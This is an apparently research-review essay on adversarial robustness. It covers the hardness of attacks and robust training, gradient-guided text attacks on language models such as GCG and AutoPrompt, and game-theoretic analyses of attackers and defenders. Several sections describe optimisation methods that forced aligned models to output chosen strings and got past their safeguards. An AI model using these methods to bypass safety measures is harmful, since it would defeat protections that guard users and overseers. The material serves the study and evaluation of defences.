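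*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi proved the same for the special case of adversarial attacks. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition names three variables or their negations, at least one of which must be true.

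The proof turns the list of conditions into a network. A simplified version uses one pixel per variable. Every pixel starts at 0.5, and the attacker can move it anywhere between 0 and 1. A steep ramp made of two ReLU units rounds each pixel to 0 for false or 1 for true. The rest needs only a few operations:

- "Not a" is 1 − a.
- "a or b or c" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 only if all three are 0.
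- "All m conditions hold" is ReLU(c₁ + … + cₘ − (m − 1)), which is 1 only if every condition c is 1.

The network gives one label if the last output is 1 and another if it is 0. The original image sets every variable to false. If that does not already satisfy every condition on the list, an adversarial example exists exactly when some other choice of values does. A quick attack that worked on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3SAT quickly. Gradient ascent does not help here because the output stays at zero until every condition holds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

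The defender's problem appears to be harder still. The defender must find weights for which *every* allowed change fails to fool the network. Even checking one set of weights is slow, because it requires solving the attacker's problem of deciding whether any allowed change succeeds. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding robust weights is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, which contains the problems that would be in NP if someone could solve any NP problem instantly. Most researchers expect this class to be strictly harder than NP. If so, even a perfect attack that took no time would not make robust training easy in general.

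The theorem applies even when the defender wants robustness on a single input. It includes a rule about which weights are valid, and the hard cases depend on that rule. Without it, the defender could set every weight to zero, and the network would give the same answer to every input and be impossible to fool.

The theorem also covers only defences that work by choosing weights. Marro and Lombardi propose another kind, Counter-Attack, which runs an attack on each incoming input and flags the input if the attack finds a point within ε that the model labels differently. An exact attack would always flag an adversarial example made with a budget of ε, because the original input is within ε of it and has a different label. An attacker with a larger budget then faces the Σ₂ᴾ problem. Counter-Attack requires an exact attack for every prediction, and it also flags harmless inputs near a decision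 boundary. The guarantee no longer holds if a gradient attack replaces the exact one.

### What the theorems mean for trained networks

If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, every fast attack, including any future one, fails on some ReLU network. The theorems do not establish whether trained networks are among the hard cases, or how often an attack will miss. A proof of this kind needs only one family of hard cases, and Marro and Lombardi chose theirs without considering whether training would produce them. They would have liked an average-case result, but it would require assumptions about the data, and such proofs are very difficult.

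The attacker's problem is easy to solve exactly for some restricted classifiers. FGSM does so for logistic regression, and Marro and Lombardi cite a fast exact method for classifiers based on quadratic polynomials. Verification can also be feasible when the worst-case number of cases is enormous. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Checking every combination of active and inactive units would mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, yet the verifier proved several properties of these networks. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the verifier avoids most of the case-splitting by deriving limits that determine whether a unit is active, much as Tjeng and colleagues' verifier does.

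Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap in difficulty between attack and defence helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences. They note that problems with the same "exists, for all" structure as defence are much harder in practice than NP-complete ones. But they also list simpler advantages for the attacker, who can study the finished model and concentrate on one input, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy. Those advantages would exist even if both problems were easy, so broken defences cannot show that computational hardness is the cause.

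## How well do gradients work when the input is text?

Changing a pixel value from 120 to 121 hardly alters an image, but text has no change that small. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can replace, add or delete a token, but can't move part of the way from "cat" to "dog". A gradient still exists, because the model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the loss varies smoothly with those numbers. But the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, and replacing a token makes the much larger change to another token's embedding.

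The attacker's limits and goal are usually different too. In many attacks on language models, the attacker can choose any tokens for a fixed number of positions, often a suffix to the input. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. The goal is typically to make the model produce a chosen target text, so the attacker tries to minimize the cross-entropy loss on that text.

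### Estimating the effect of a swap

Gradient attacks on text use the same linear approximation as FGSM. Write e_a for the embedding of the current token at some position, e_b for the embedding of a possible replacement, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Then

$$\text{change in loss} \;\approx\; g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A single gradient computation covers every position, and the estimates for the whole vocabulary then need little more than a matrix multiplication. Testing every single-token swap in a 20-token suffix exactly would take about 640,000 forward passes.

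A swap is a large step, so the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, u and v, and the loss is

$$L = 3 - 2u - v + u^2$$

The current token, A, has the embedding (0, 0) and a loss of 3. The gradient there is (−2, −1), and the attacker can swap A for B or C.

| Swap | New embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | (2, 0) | −4 | 0 |
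| A → C | (0, 2) | −2 | −2 |

The estimate favours B, although B is no better than A. Between A and B, the loss falls to 2 at the halfway point and then climbs back to 3. An image attack could stop halfway, but no token has that embedding. Attackers usually deal with this by using the estimates only to draw up a shortlist, then running each shortlisted swap through the model and keeping the best. If B and C are both on the shortlist, two forward passes show that C is better.

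### From HotFlip to greedy coordinate gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the estimate to fool a classifier that read news stories one character at a time. The search kept the ten most promising altered texts at each stage and recomputed the gradient for each. It ranked changes by their estimated effect, without testing them first, and could change up to 10% of the characters. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in its wrong answer.

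Swapping whole words was much harder, because replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer too. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and ruled out very common words such as "the". With one or two swaps, they caused errors on only 2% of the sentences that a sentiment classifier had classified correctly.

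Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, added the exact check. Their program picks one position, shortlists the replacements with the best estimates and tests each with a forward pass. They wanted to find out what language models had learned, not to attack them, so they searched for words that would make a model judge whether a film review was positive. With these words, the model RoBERTa was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for a prompt they had written by hand.

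In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which extends AutoPrompt by shortlisting swaps for every position, testing a random sample from all the shortlists and keeping the best one. With the same number of swaps tested per step, GCG made the language model Vicuna output 88 of 100 chosen strings exactly, while AutoPrompt managed 25. AutoPrompt probably wastes many steps on positions where no swap helps much, while GCG can change whichever position gives the largest gain.

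GCG is still slow compared with attacks on images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical run as 500 steps with 512 trials each to optimise a 20-token suffix, which takes 256,000 forward passes. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each step tests only about one in 1,250 of the possible single-token swaps.

### How good is the shortlist?

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how well the gradient's estimate predicts the real effect of a swap. They were looking for short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They took texts from earlier GCG runs, drew new swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and recorded which ones helped. Tokens near the top of this list were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but the largest gains were concentrated near the top.

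Cardoso and colleagues also drew replacements from the model's next-token predictions. Many of the replacements that helped had poor gradient estimates. A search that relies on the gradient alone would rarely try the ones with the worst estimates, which were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

The search also gets stuck in local optima, as PGD does on images. Three GCG runs from the same starting text typically ended with activations that differed by a fifth of the feature's highest activation on ordinary text. In 62% of cases, starting from text written by a language model gave a better result than starting from random tokens.

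GCG makes its final choice using forward passes, so the gradient does not have to be exact. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with a gradient predicted from one of the model's intermediate layers. The search then ran 1.5 to 3 times as many trials in the same time and found successful suffixes at least twice as fast in the settings where it found any.

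### Searching between the tokens

Another approach lets the search move through embeddings that belong to no token. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced one such method, GBDA. It gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position, feeds the model a weighted mixture of their embeddings, and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. Random noise and a "temperature" setting control how close each mixture comes to a single token. The attacker then draws real tokens from the final probabilities. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), GBDA can also penalise text that reads unnaturally or strays from the original meaning.

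A mixture of tokens with a low loss may not correspond to any text with a low loss. In the two-number example, an equal mixture of A and B has a loss of 2, but each token alone has a loss of 3. Zou and colleagues tested GBDA and PEZ, another method that optimises embeddings before converting them to tokens, on the same 100 strings, and neither produced an exact match.

Some attacks change the embeddings and never convert them back to text. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) describes one that changes the embeddings at all the attacked positions at once, in steps along the sign of the gradient, much like PGD but without the projection that limits the total change. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) calls such attacks considerably more powerful than those restricted to tokens. But the attacker must run the model and insert embeddings directly into it, which a person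 typing into a chat window cannot do. Each model also has its own embeddings, so an attack on one cannot be copied directly to another.

An attack on embeddings measures a stronger attacker than one who can only type. If no choice of embeddings at the attacked positions could produce the target, no choice of tokens there could either. But embeddings can succeed where tokens fail, because they may be unlike those of any text. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), changes to the embeddings clearly altered the model's internal representations, yet matching each altered embedding to the nearest token in the vocabulary gave back the original text every time.

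*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) proposes training against changes of up to ε around each token's embedding, because searching over real tokens takes too much computation to repeat throughout training. With this limit, resistance to embedding changes does not guarantee resistance to token swaps, because a real swap may move an embedding further than ε. Ebrahimi and colleagues had already seen signs of this with their news classifier. Their character attack succeeded 98% of the time against the ordinary version, 87% against one trained with noise in its embeddings, and 69% against one trained on real character changes.

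### Searching for answers known to exist

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built problems with known solutions to measure how often searches over text miss an answer that exists. SoundnessBench takes a similar approach for images.

They used GPT-2, an early language model small enough for brute force. They put up to a million different token sequences in front of each of several pieces of Wikipedia text and recorded what the model produced next. After "Barack", for example, the next token is nearly always "Obama", but if the preceding words are "The first name [", the model is likely to close the bracket instead. They kept texts with such rare continuations and made the rarest one the target, with a probability fixed at one in a million. An attack succeeded if it found any sequence that led to the target, even if brute force had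 found a different one.

Carlini and colleagues tested GBDA and ARCA, a gradient-guided search over tokens, on eight sets of problems in which the attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens. They then repeated the test with longer sequences to make the task easier.

| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
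| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Even with ten times as many tokens, the better attack failed on more than two-thirds of problems that had a solution. PGD missed much less often in most cases on small image networks. The test shows that a failed gradient search over text was very weak evidence of robustness at the time. It covers only one old model, and Carlini and colleagues published it a month before GCG appeared, so it doesn't show how GCG would have done.

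Carlini and colleagues also attacked language models that accept images, and PGD on the pixels produced the chosen output every time. These models convert an image into vectors and process them alongside the token embeddings. The result therefore shows that successful vectors exist, but not whether any text would have the same effect.

### Is the gradient still the strongest guide?

The best programs that search by swapping tokens still use the gradient, but they only modestly outperform those that don't. Using the gradient is probably not the strongest way to find an effective input overall.

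*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four open models with 8 to 26 billion weights. It gave every run the same compute limit and ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached. PAL, a variant of GCG that samples its candidates slightly differently, did best, with an average rank of about 3. MAC, which adds momentum to GCG's gradient, averaged about 3.5, and GCG about 4.5. HotFlip came last, and GBDA and PEZ were also well behind the leaders.

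The most informative result is for RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. Its average rank was about 5, so using the gradient improved the average rank by roughly two places out of 14. The difference between PAL and RAL is statistically significant, but the difference between RAL and GCG is not. Leaving out the gradient saves little computation, since forward passes take up most of the computation in this kind of search. RAL's good result therefore suggests that testing swaps and keeping the best accounts for much of the attack's success, even when the shortlist is random. RAL still needs the model's output probabilities to compute the loss, so an attacker who sees only the model's replies could not use it.

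Ranks do not show how far apart the losses were, and Ben-Tov and Sharif did not tune each method to each model. But the methods ranked in a similar order when they scored them by the attacker's goal instead of the loss, and when they attacked four document-search models.

*Claudini* (2026) also points to gradient-guided search as the best starting point. It tested how well 33 existing methods could find a 15-token input that made a model output ten random tokens, a purely mathematical task. The strongest method was derived from GCG. An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, then wrote and tested about 100 new versions, the best of which reached a loss ten times lower than that of any existing method after automatic tuning. The agent made most of its progress by combining and tuning parts of earlier methods.

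The same test has a simple solution that these searches tend to miss. Ten of the 15 tokens could spell out the target, and the other five could be an instruction to repeat it. Only one AI agent, running GPT-5.5, came up with this. A person might think of it quickly, but a program that swaps one token at a time would probably have to go through many versions no better than the starting text.

Comparisons on practical goals are harder to interpret. Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers, partly because a general-purpose model has no single task to get wrong. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) reports that random search got past the safeguards of ten models with an average success rate of 89%, compared with 28% for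 GCG and 13% for attacks written by another language model. But the random search also used a template written by people, and GCG did not. Ben-Tov and Sharif later tested a template of this kind separately and found that most of the attack's success came from the template. The 89% is therefore poor evidence that random search is a better optimiser than GCG.

Language models can also attack by proposing whole texts and revising them after seeing the result, but Ben-Tov and Sharif note that these attacks are limited to text the model would write. Researchers can instead use reinforcement learning to train a model to attack, rewarding the attempts that work. This training takes a lot of compute, but the trained model can then produce many inputs without a new search for each.

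Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences using gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the other three approaches. People succeeded in every scenario they tried, but on images, the paper says, simple programs such as PGD break defences far more effectively than any person could. The researchers chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence, so their results do not rank the four approaches under equal conditions. On one defence where they report results for both, the gradient attack did almost as well as reinforcement learning.

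## Is a gradient attack a best response in the game-theoretic sense?

Whether an attack is a best response depends on the rules of the game and the quality of the search. In the usual zero-sum game, the defender chooses the model's weights, the attacker chooses an allowed change for each input, and the attacker's payoff is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong.

A white-box attacker reads the finished weights before choosing how to change the input. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the defender as the leader and the attacker as the follower. If the attacker instead works on a substitute model and never sees the real one, neither side can react to the other's choice, so Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) treat this case as a simultaneous game in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. The usual solution to a simultaneous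 game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

### The leader has to predict the follower

A Stackelberg leader wants the move that leaves it best off after the follower has replied, so it needs to know what the best reply will be. Suppose a defender uses PGD to compare two classifiers:

| Classifier | Error under PGD | Error under the best response |
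|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% |
| B | 35% | 37% |

A defender who relied on PGD would deploy classifier A and suffer 13 points more error than necessary, because PGD falls 20 points short of the best response on A but only 2 points short on B. If the shortfalls had been equal, PGD would have ranked the two classifiers correctly. If PGD never fell more than 3 points short on any classifier, the defender's choice could be at most 3 points worse than the best one available.

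Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, proved that the leader's problem has a solution for ReLU networks of a fixed width and depth. The outputs of such a network change continuously with its weights and input, so for weights of limited size, some setting must give the lowest worst-case loss. They also proved that if the loss is the Carlini-Wagner margin, the network with those weights has the highest robust accuracy of any network with the same structure. The proofs assume that the attacker always finds the true maximum and the defender finds the best weights. Adversarial training tries to solve the same problem, but its gradient methods only approximate both.

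### When one gradient step is the best response

FGSM is an exact best response to logistic regression because the score is linear. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, extended this to a game in which the defender can alter the input too. They assume that:

- There are two classes, and the classifier's answer on the unaltered input counts as correct.
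- The attacker and the defender each add a change of ℓ2 length at most ε, simultaneously, and the classifier sees the result of both.
- The attacker scores +1 if the label flips and −1 if it does not, and the defender scores the opposite.
- The attacker can choose a different change for each input, but the defender must add the same change to every input. Either may choose a strategy at random.
- The classifier's score is linear within a distance of 2ε around each input.
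- Each player knows the other's strategy, the linear score around each input and the full distribution of the data.

The fast gradient method, the ℓ2 version of FGSM, moves the input a distance ε straight towards the decision boundary. When the score is linear, the attacker's and defender's effects on it add up, so no other allowed change pushes the score further in the harmful direction, whatever the defender adds. This step is therefore a best response to every defence in the game.

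The defender's best reply is the shift that protects the most inputs. Suppose each input is a single number, the boundary is at 0 and ε is 1, with 60% of inputs at 0.5 and 40% at −0.5. The attack moves the first group to −0.5 and the second to 0.5, so both cross the boundary. Adding 0.75 brings the first group back to 0.25 but pushes the second further the wrong way, to 1.25. No single shift can correct both groups, so the defender protects the larger one and the attack succeeds on the other 40%. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

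Pal and Vidal call the defence randomised smoothing because it picks at random among the equally good shifts, which in this example lie between 0.5 and 1. They note that one fixed shift from the set would work just as well. Randomised smoothing usually means adding Gaussian noise, but their proof does not show that Gaussian noise is optimal.

The weakest assumption is linearity. It rules out every input within 2ε of a place where flat pieces of the boundary meet, and that region can be large. Pal and Vidal consider the assumption reasonable for ReLU networks because the meeting places themselves take up no volume.

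Their experiment, on pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, does little to settle the question. On MNIST without a defence, the fast gradient method lowered accuracy to 53.3% and PGD only to 71.9%, although PGD's many small steps normally lower accuracy more than a single large one. These figures are for "approximate accuracy". If that means accuracy under the game's own linear approximation, the single step does better by construction.

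### Why fixed strategies keep changing

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) let the defender choose almost any two-class classifier and asked whether the game still has an equilibrium when neither side randomises. It can have a trivial one if the attacker faces no penalty for changing inputs. For example, when the two classes have bell-shaped distributions, the attacker can push every input towards the boundary without changing where the best boundary lies.

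Pinot and colleagues therefore penalize the attacker slightly, either for the share of inputs it moves or for the average distance it moves them. This attacker moves an input only if it can flip the label, so it moves only inputs within ε of the boundary. Under the first penalty, it moves them across the boundary. The strip just inside the positive side then contains only negative inputs that the attacker has moved there. The defender does better by relabelling the strip as negative, but that shifts the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best. Pinot and colleagues proved that with either penalty, no pair of fixed strategies is an equilibrium.

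They conclude that no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack. This is consistent with the result of Gao and colleagues, who found an optimal deterministic network. A leader cannot revise its move after seeing the attack, so to be optimal it needs only the lowest worst-case loss. A classifier can achieve that even if another classifier would have done better against the particular attack it then faces.

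### What a coin flip gains

Suppose that each of two attacks fools one of two classifiers. The numbers are the defender's loss:

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack 2 | 0 | 1 |

A defender who commits to either classifier always loses, because the attacker picks the matching attack. If the defender instead uses classifier 1 with probability p, and the attacker knows p but not which classifier was drawn, attack 1 succeeds with probability p and attack 2 with probability 1 − p. The attacker picks the attack more likely to succeed, so the defender does best with p = ½, which halves the loss. In equilibrium, the attacker must also choose each attack with probability ½, because the defender could avoid a predictable attack by using the other classifier.

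Meunier and colleagues proved that if both sides can randomise, the general game has at least an approximate equilibrium, provided that the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. If the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers, the game has an exact equilibrium. In their example with points on a line, a defender who knows that the attacker always moves the "minus" points to +1 can cut the error rate from 75% to 50% by always using the classifier that labels those points correctly at +1.

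Meunier and colleagues showed that an attacker who moves second never needs to randomise, because there is always a best response that makes one fixed change to each input, even against a randomised defender. A white-box gradient attack, which returns one altered image per input, therefore has the form of a best response, though the image it returns may not be the best choice.

Fenaux and colleagues measured a real game of this form, using attacks that transfer from a substitute model. The defender deploys either an ordinary ImageNet classifier or one built to resist attacks, and the attacker chooses which kind to use as the substitute. With a gradient attack called VNI-FGSM, the average error rates were:

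| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

At equilibrium, the defender deploys an ordinary model 21.53% of the time, and the error rate is 36.07%. A defender who has to announce one type of model in advance does best with the defended type, which gives an error rate of 36.41%. Keeping the choice secret therefore lowers the error rate by only 0.34 points. Across nine attacks and two datasets, secrecy helped the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. Announcing the odds would not hurt the defender in a zero-sum game, as long as the draw itself stayed secret.

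### When gradients cancel

Against a defender who picks a classifier at random, the standard white-box method is to run PGD on the average loss of all the classifiers, weighted by their probabilities. This also averages their gradients. If two gradients are equal and opposite at the original input, they cancel, and PGD started from there never moves. A random start would usually fix that, but partial cancellation is harder to escape. Take two linear classifiers, each used half the time, with scores

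$$s_1 = 0.9 + 0.6\,\delta_1 + 0.8\,\delta_2, \qquad s_2 = 0.9 + 0.6\,\delta_1 - 0.8\,\delta_2$$

A positive score means the classification is correct, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1. The two δ₂ terms cancel in the average gradient at the original input, so PGD lowers δ₁ and leaves δ₂ unchanged.

| Change (δ₁, δ₂) | s₁ | s₂ | Average cross-entropy | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
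| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0 |
| (−1, 0), found by PGD | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.1 | 1.18 | 0.51 | ½ |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.18 | −0.1 | 0.51 | ½ |

PGD has found the global maximum of the average cross-entropy, so more steps and restarts cannot help. But the resulting example fools neither classifier, while an attack aimed at either one succeeds half the time.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved that this weakness is general. When the classifiers are linear, each step of PGD on the average loss is the same as a step against a single "auxiliary" classifier, which may not be one the defender uses. The attack can therefore fail even when a successful change exists.

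Their alternative, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each one, it finds the direction in which the decision boundary is closest and adds enough of it to the current change to fool that classifier, if the budget allows. It keeps the new change only if the defender's expected accuracy does not rise, so it accepts or rejects each change based on the actual payoff instead of the average loss. For linear classifiers that all start out correct, ARC is guaranteed to find a successful change if there is one, though not necessarily the most harmful. On neural networks, it repeats the process in small steps with a new linear approximation each time, and the guarantee no longer applies.

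Dbouk and Shanbhag tested ARC on a defence that Pinot and colleagues had proposed. It trains one network adversarially, trains a second on adversarial examples against the first, and picks between them at random. Pinot and colleagues had reported 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Using a small network, ResNet-20, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Dbouk and Shanbhag found:

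| Defence | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One network | PGD | 45.66% |
| Random choice of two | PGD on the average loss | 61.10% |
| Random choice of two | The same, with 10 random restarts | 62.95% |
| Random choice of two | ARC | 40.71% |

An apparent gain of 15 points became a loss of 5. Restarts made PGD slightly weaker, probably because the attack keeps the run with the highest average loss, which does not always cause the most errors. The pair also did worse than the single network for all five network designs tested on CIFAR-10, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

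The single networks were tested only against PGD in these comparisons, so their scores may be too high. But when Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the odds of using each network and attacked with ARC each time, the defence was strongest when it didn't randomise and always used the first network.

A second defence, which did even worse, picks among three networks trained so that adversarial examples for one rarely fool the others. Each network was about 87% accurate on examples made for another, so fooling only one of the three would leave about 58% accuracy. PGD on the average loss reduced accuracy to 43.36% and ARC reduced it to 14.88%, so ARC must often have fooled two or three networks with one image.

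These results do not refute the theory in favour of randomising. Pinot and colleagues proved that, in their game, mixing any fixed classifier with the best response to the optimal attack on it lowers the worst-case loss if the mixing probabilities are suitable. The theorem assumes exact best responses, but their experiment used only approximate ones. Meunier and colleagues reported that their mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by more than a point, but the attack they used, a version of Auto-PGD adapted to mixtures, may share the weakness.

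### Comparing PGD with an exact best response

An attacker can compute an exact best response to a defender who randomises over a small set of linear classifiers. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) does this by dividing the input space according to the labels that the classifiers give. With five classifiers and three classes, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations of labels. Every point with the same combination gives the attacker the same payoff, so the attacker only needs to find the point nearest the original input for each combination and choose the most harmful one within the budget.

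They then computed the best randomised attack by playing the game repeatedly. In each round, the attacker makes a best response, and the defender shifts probability away from the classifiers it fooled. The final attack picks at random among the changes from all the rounds. On 100 MNIST digits, the exact method reduced the accuracy of even the defender's best classifier to 16.8%. When PGD replaced the exact best response, that accuracy was 52%, barely lower than the 55% from attacking the average of the five classifiers.

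PGD fell this far short even though every classifier was linear. Perdomo and Singer proved that PGD can come arbitrarily close to the best response if there are two classes, some allowed change fools every classifier at once, and the loss for each classifier stops falling as soon as that classifier is wrong. This test had three classes, and they set the budget too low to guarantee that any allowed change would fool every classifier.

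The exact method is practical only for a small number of classifiers, because the number of combinations grows exponentially and the problem is NP-hard in general. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) proves a similar hardness result for randomised attacks, but also shows that an optimal randomised attack needs only a limited number of changes. Perdomo and Singer ran the repeated game with PGD on five ImageNet networks, for which they had no exact method. This attack left the best network with 24.2% accuracy, compared with 55% for an attack on the average, so PGD can be much more useful when each round has its own target.

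### A learned attacker against a gradient step

Another way to look for attacks that gradient methods miss is to train a network to generate them. In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) trained an attack network by gradient ascent on the classifier's loss. The network takes an image and its correct label and returns an altered image within the ℓ∞ budget. Once trained, it needs only one forward pass per image.

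Against an ordinary MNIST classifier, with a budget of 0.1 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, FGSM caused an error rate of 44.6% and the attack network 69.7%. A second classifier was trained to minimise its worst-case loss under single gradient steps. FGSM caused errors on only 2.5% of digits, which made this classifier look almost perfectly robust, but the attack network caused errors on 49.8%. Both attacks had the same budget, so FGSM could not have been close to a best response.

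On CIFAR-10, FGSM caused more errors than the attack network on all four classifiers at the smallest budget. At the largest budget, the attack network caused more errors on the three classifiers trained to resist FGSM. On the one trained for the worst case, the error rate was 60.7% under the attack network and 46.2% under FGSM. Training against the attack network did not reliably protect against FGSM. At the smallest budgets, classifiers trained this way had an error rate under FGSM of 5.8% on MNIST but 73.1% on CIFAR-10. Since FGSM takes only one gradient step, the experiment does not show that a learned attacker would beat PGD.

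### How approximate is "approximate"?

Calling a gradient attack an "approximate best response" is reasonable if the claim states the payoff, the allowed moves and what the attacker knows, and includes some check on how far the attack falls short. For example, on the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues checked exactly, the error rate PGD achieved was below the true worst-case rate by anywhere from less than one to almost ten percentage points.

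A check of how close a gradient attack comes to a best response against one kind of defender may not apply to another. Against the defender that chose randomly between two networks, PGD on the average loss fell at least 20 points short of the best response, and the true gap may be larger because ARC also only approximates the best response.

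## What happens when a model is trained against an approximate best response?

Adversarial training, the most common defence against gradient attacks, trains a model on adversarial examples made against its current weights. These examples only approximate the attacker's best response, so if the training attack is weak, the finished model can remain vulnerable to stronger attacks.

### The training loop

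Mądry and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images in place of the originals, and average it over the batch.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the training attack took 7 PGD steps of 2/255 each. Each weight update therefore needed eight gradient computations per image, seven for the attack and one for the weights, compared with one in ordinary training. The attack used a single random start, because each image gets a new one the next time it comes up.

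The loss on the attacked training images fell steadily, but the network has to be large enough for this training to work. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, even though networks of the same size could learn the task from unaltered images.

### Why the attacked image gives a useful gradient

For each image, the defender wants to lower the worst-case loss

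$$F(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

When the weights θ change, the worst δ changes too, so the defender seems to need to know how the attacker will react. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, removes this difficulty for very small changes. If the weights move in a direction d, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

$$F'(\theta;\, d) = \max_{\delta^*}\; d \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y)$$

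where δ* ranges over all the allowed changes that reach the highest loss. If there is only one, the gradient of F is the gradient of the ordinary loss at that δ*. The defender can then find the worst change, hold it fixed and train on the altered image.

Suppose a model has one weight θ and its loss is θδ − δ²/2, where the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1. If θ is also in that range, the attacker's best response is δ = θ. At θ = 0.6 the worst-case loss is 0.18. If the defender lowers θ to 0.5 and the attacker keeps δ at 0.6, the loss falls to 0.12. Changing δ to 0.5 raises the loss only to 0.125. The attacker gains very little from a small readjustment because the loss is flat in δ at its peak.

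Neural networks break the conditions for this simple result in three ways:

- The gradient with respect to the weights has to change continuously. It does not in networks with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, or with max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of several values.
- The attack has to find an exact maximiser, but PGD may find only an approximate one.
- The maximiser has to be unique, but several allowed changes may tie for the highest loss.

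Liang and colleagues describe a more general version of the theorem that allows ReLU units but still needs at least one exact maximiser. In the one-weight example, the correct slope at θ = 0.6 is 0.6. An attack that stopped at δ = 0.2 would give a slope of 0.2, which has the right sign but is too small. An attack that stayed at δ = 0 would give a slope of zero, so training would stall. One that ended at δ = −0.1 would push the weight in the wrong direction.

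Training can be uneven even with exact maximisers, because a small change in the weights can make a different peak the highest, and the gradient of F then jumps. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) derives a bound on this jump that grows with the distance between the two perturbations. The peaks that Mądry and colleagues found on real images were far apart.

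### One worst case may not be enough

Mądry and colleagues also stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a nonzero gradient at any single maximiser gives the defender a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false when several maximisers tie.

Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, gives a short counterexample in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023). If the loss is θδ and δ can be anything from −1 to 1, the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. If the defender trains against δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so a descent step lowers θ. But any step away from zero, however small, raises the worst-case loss.

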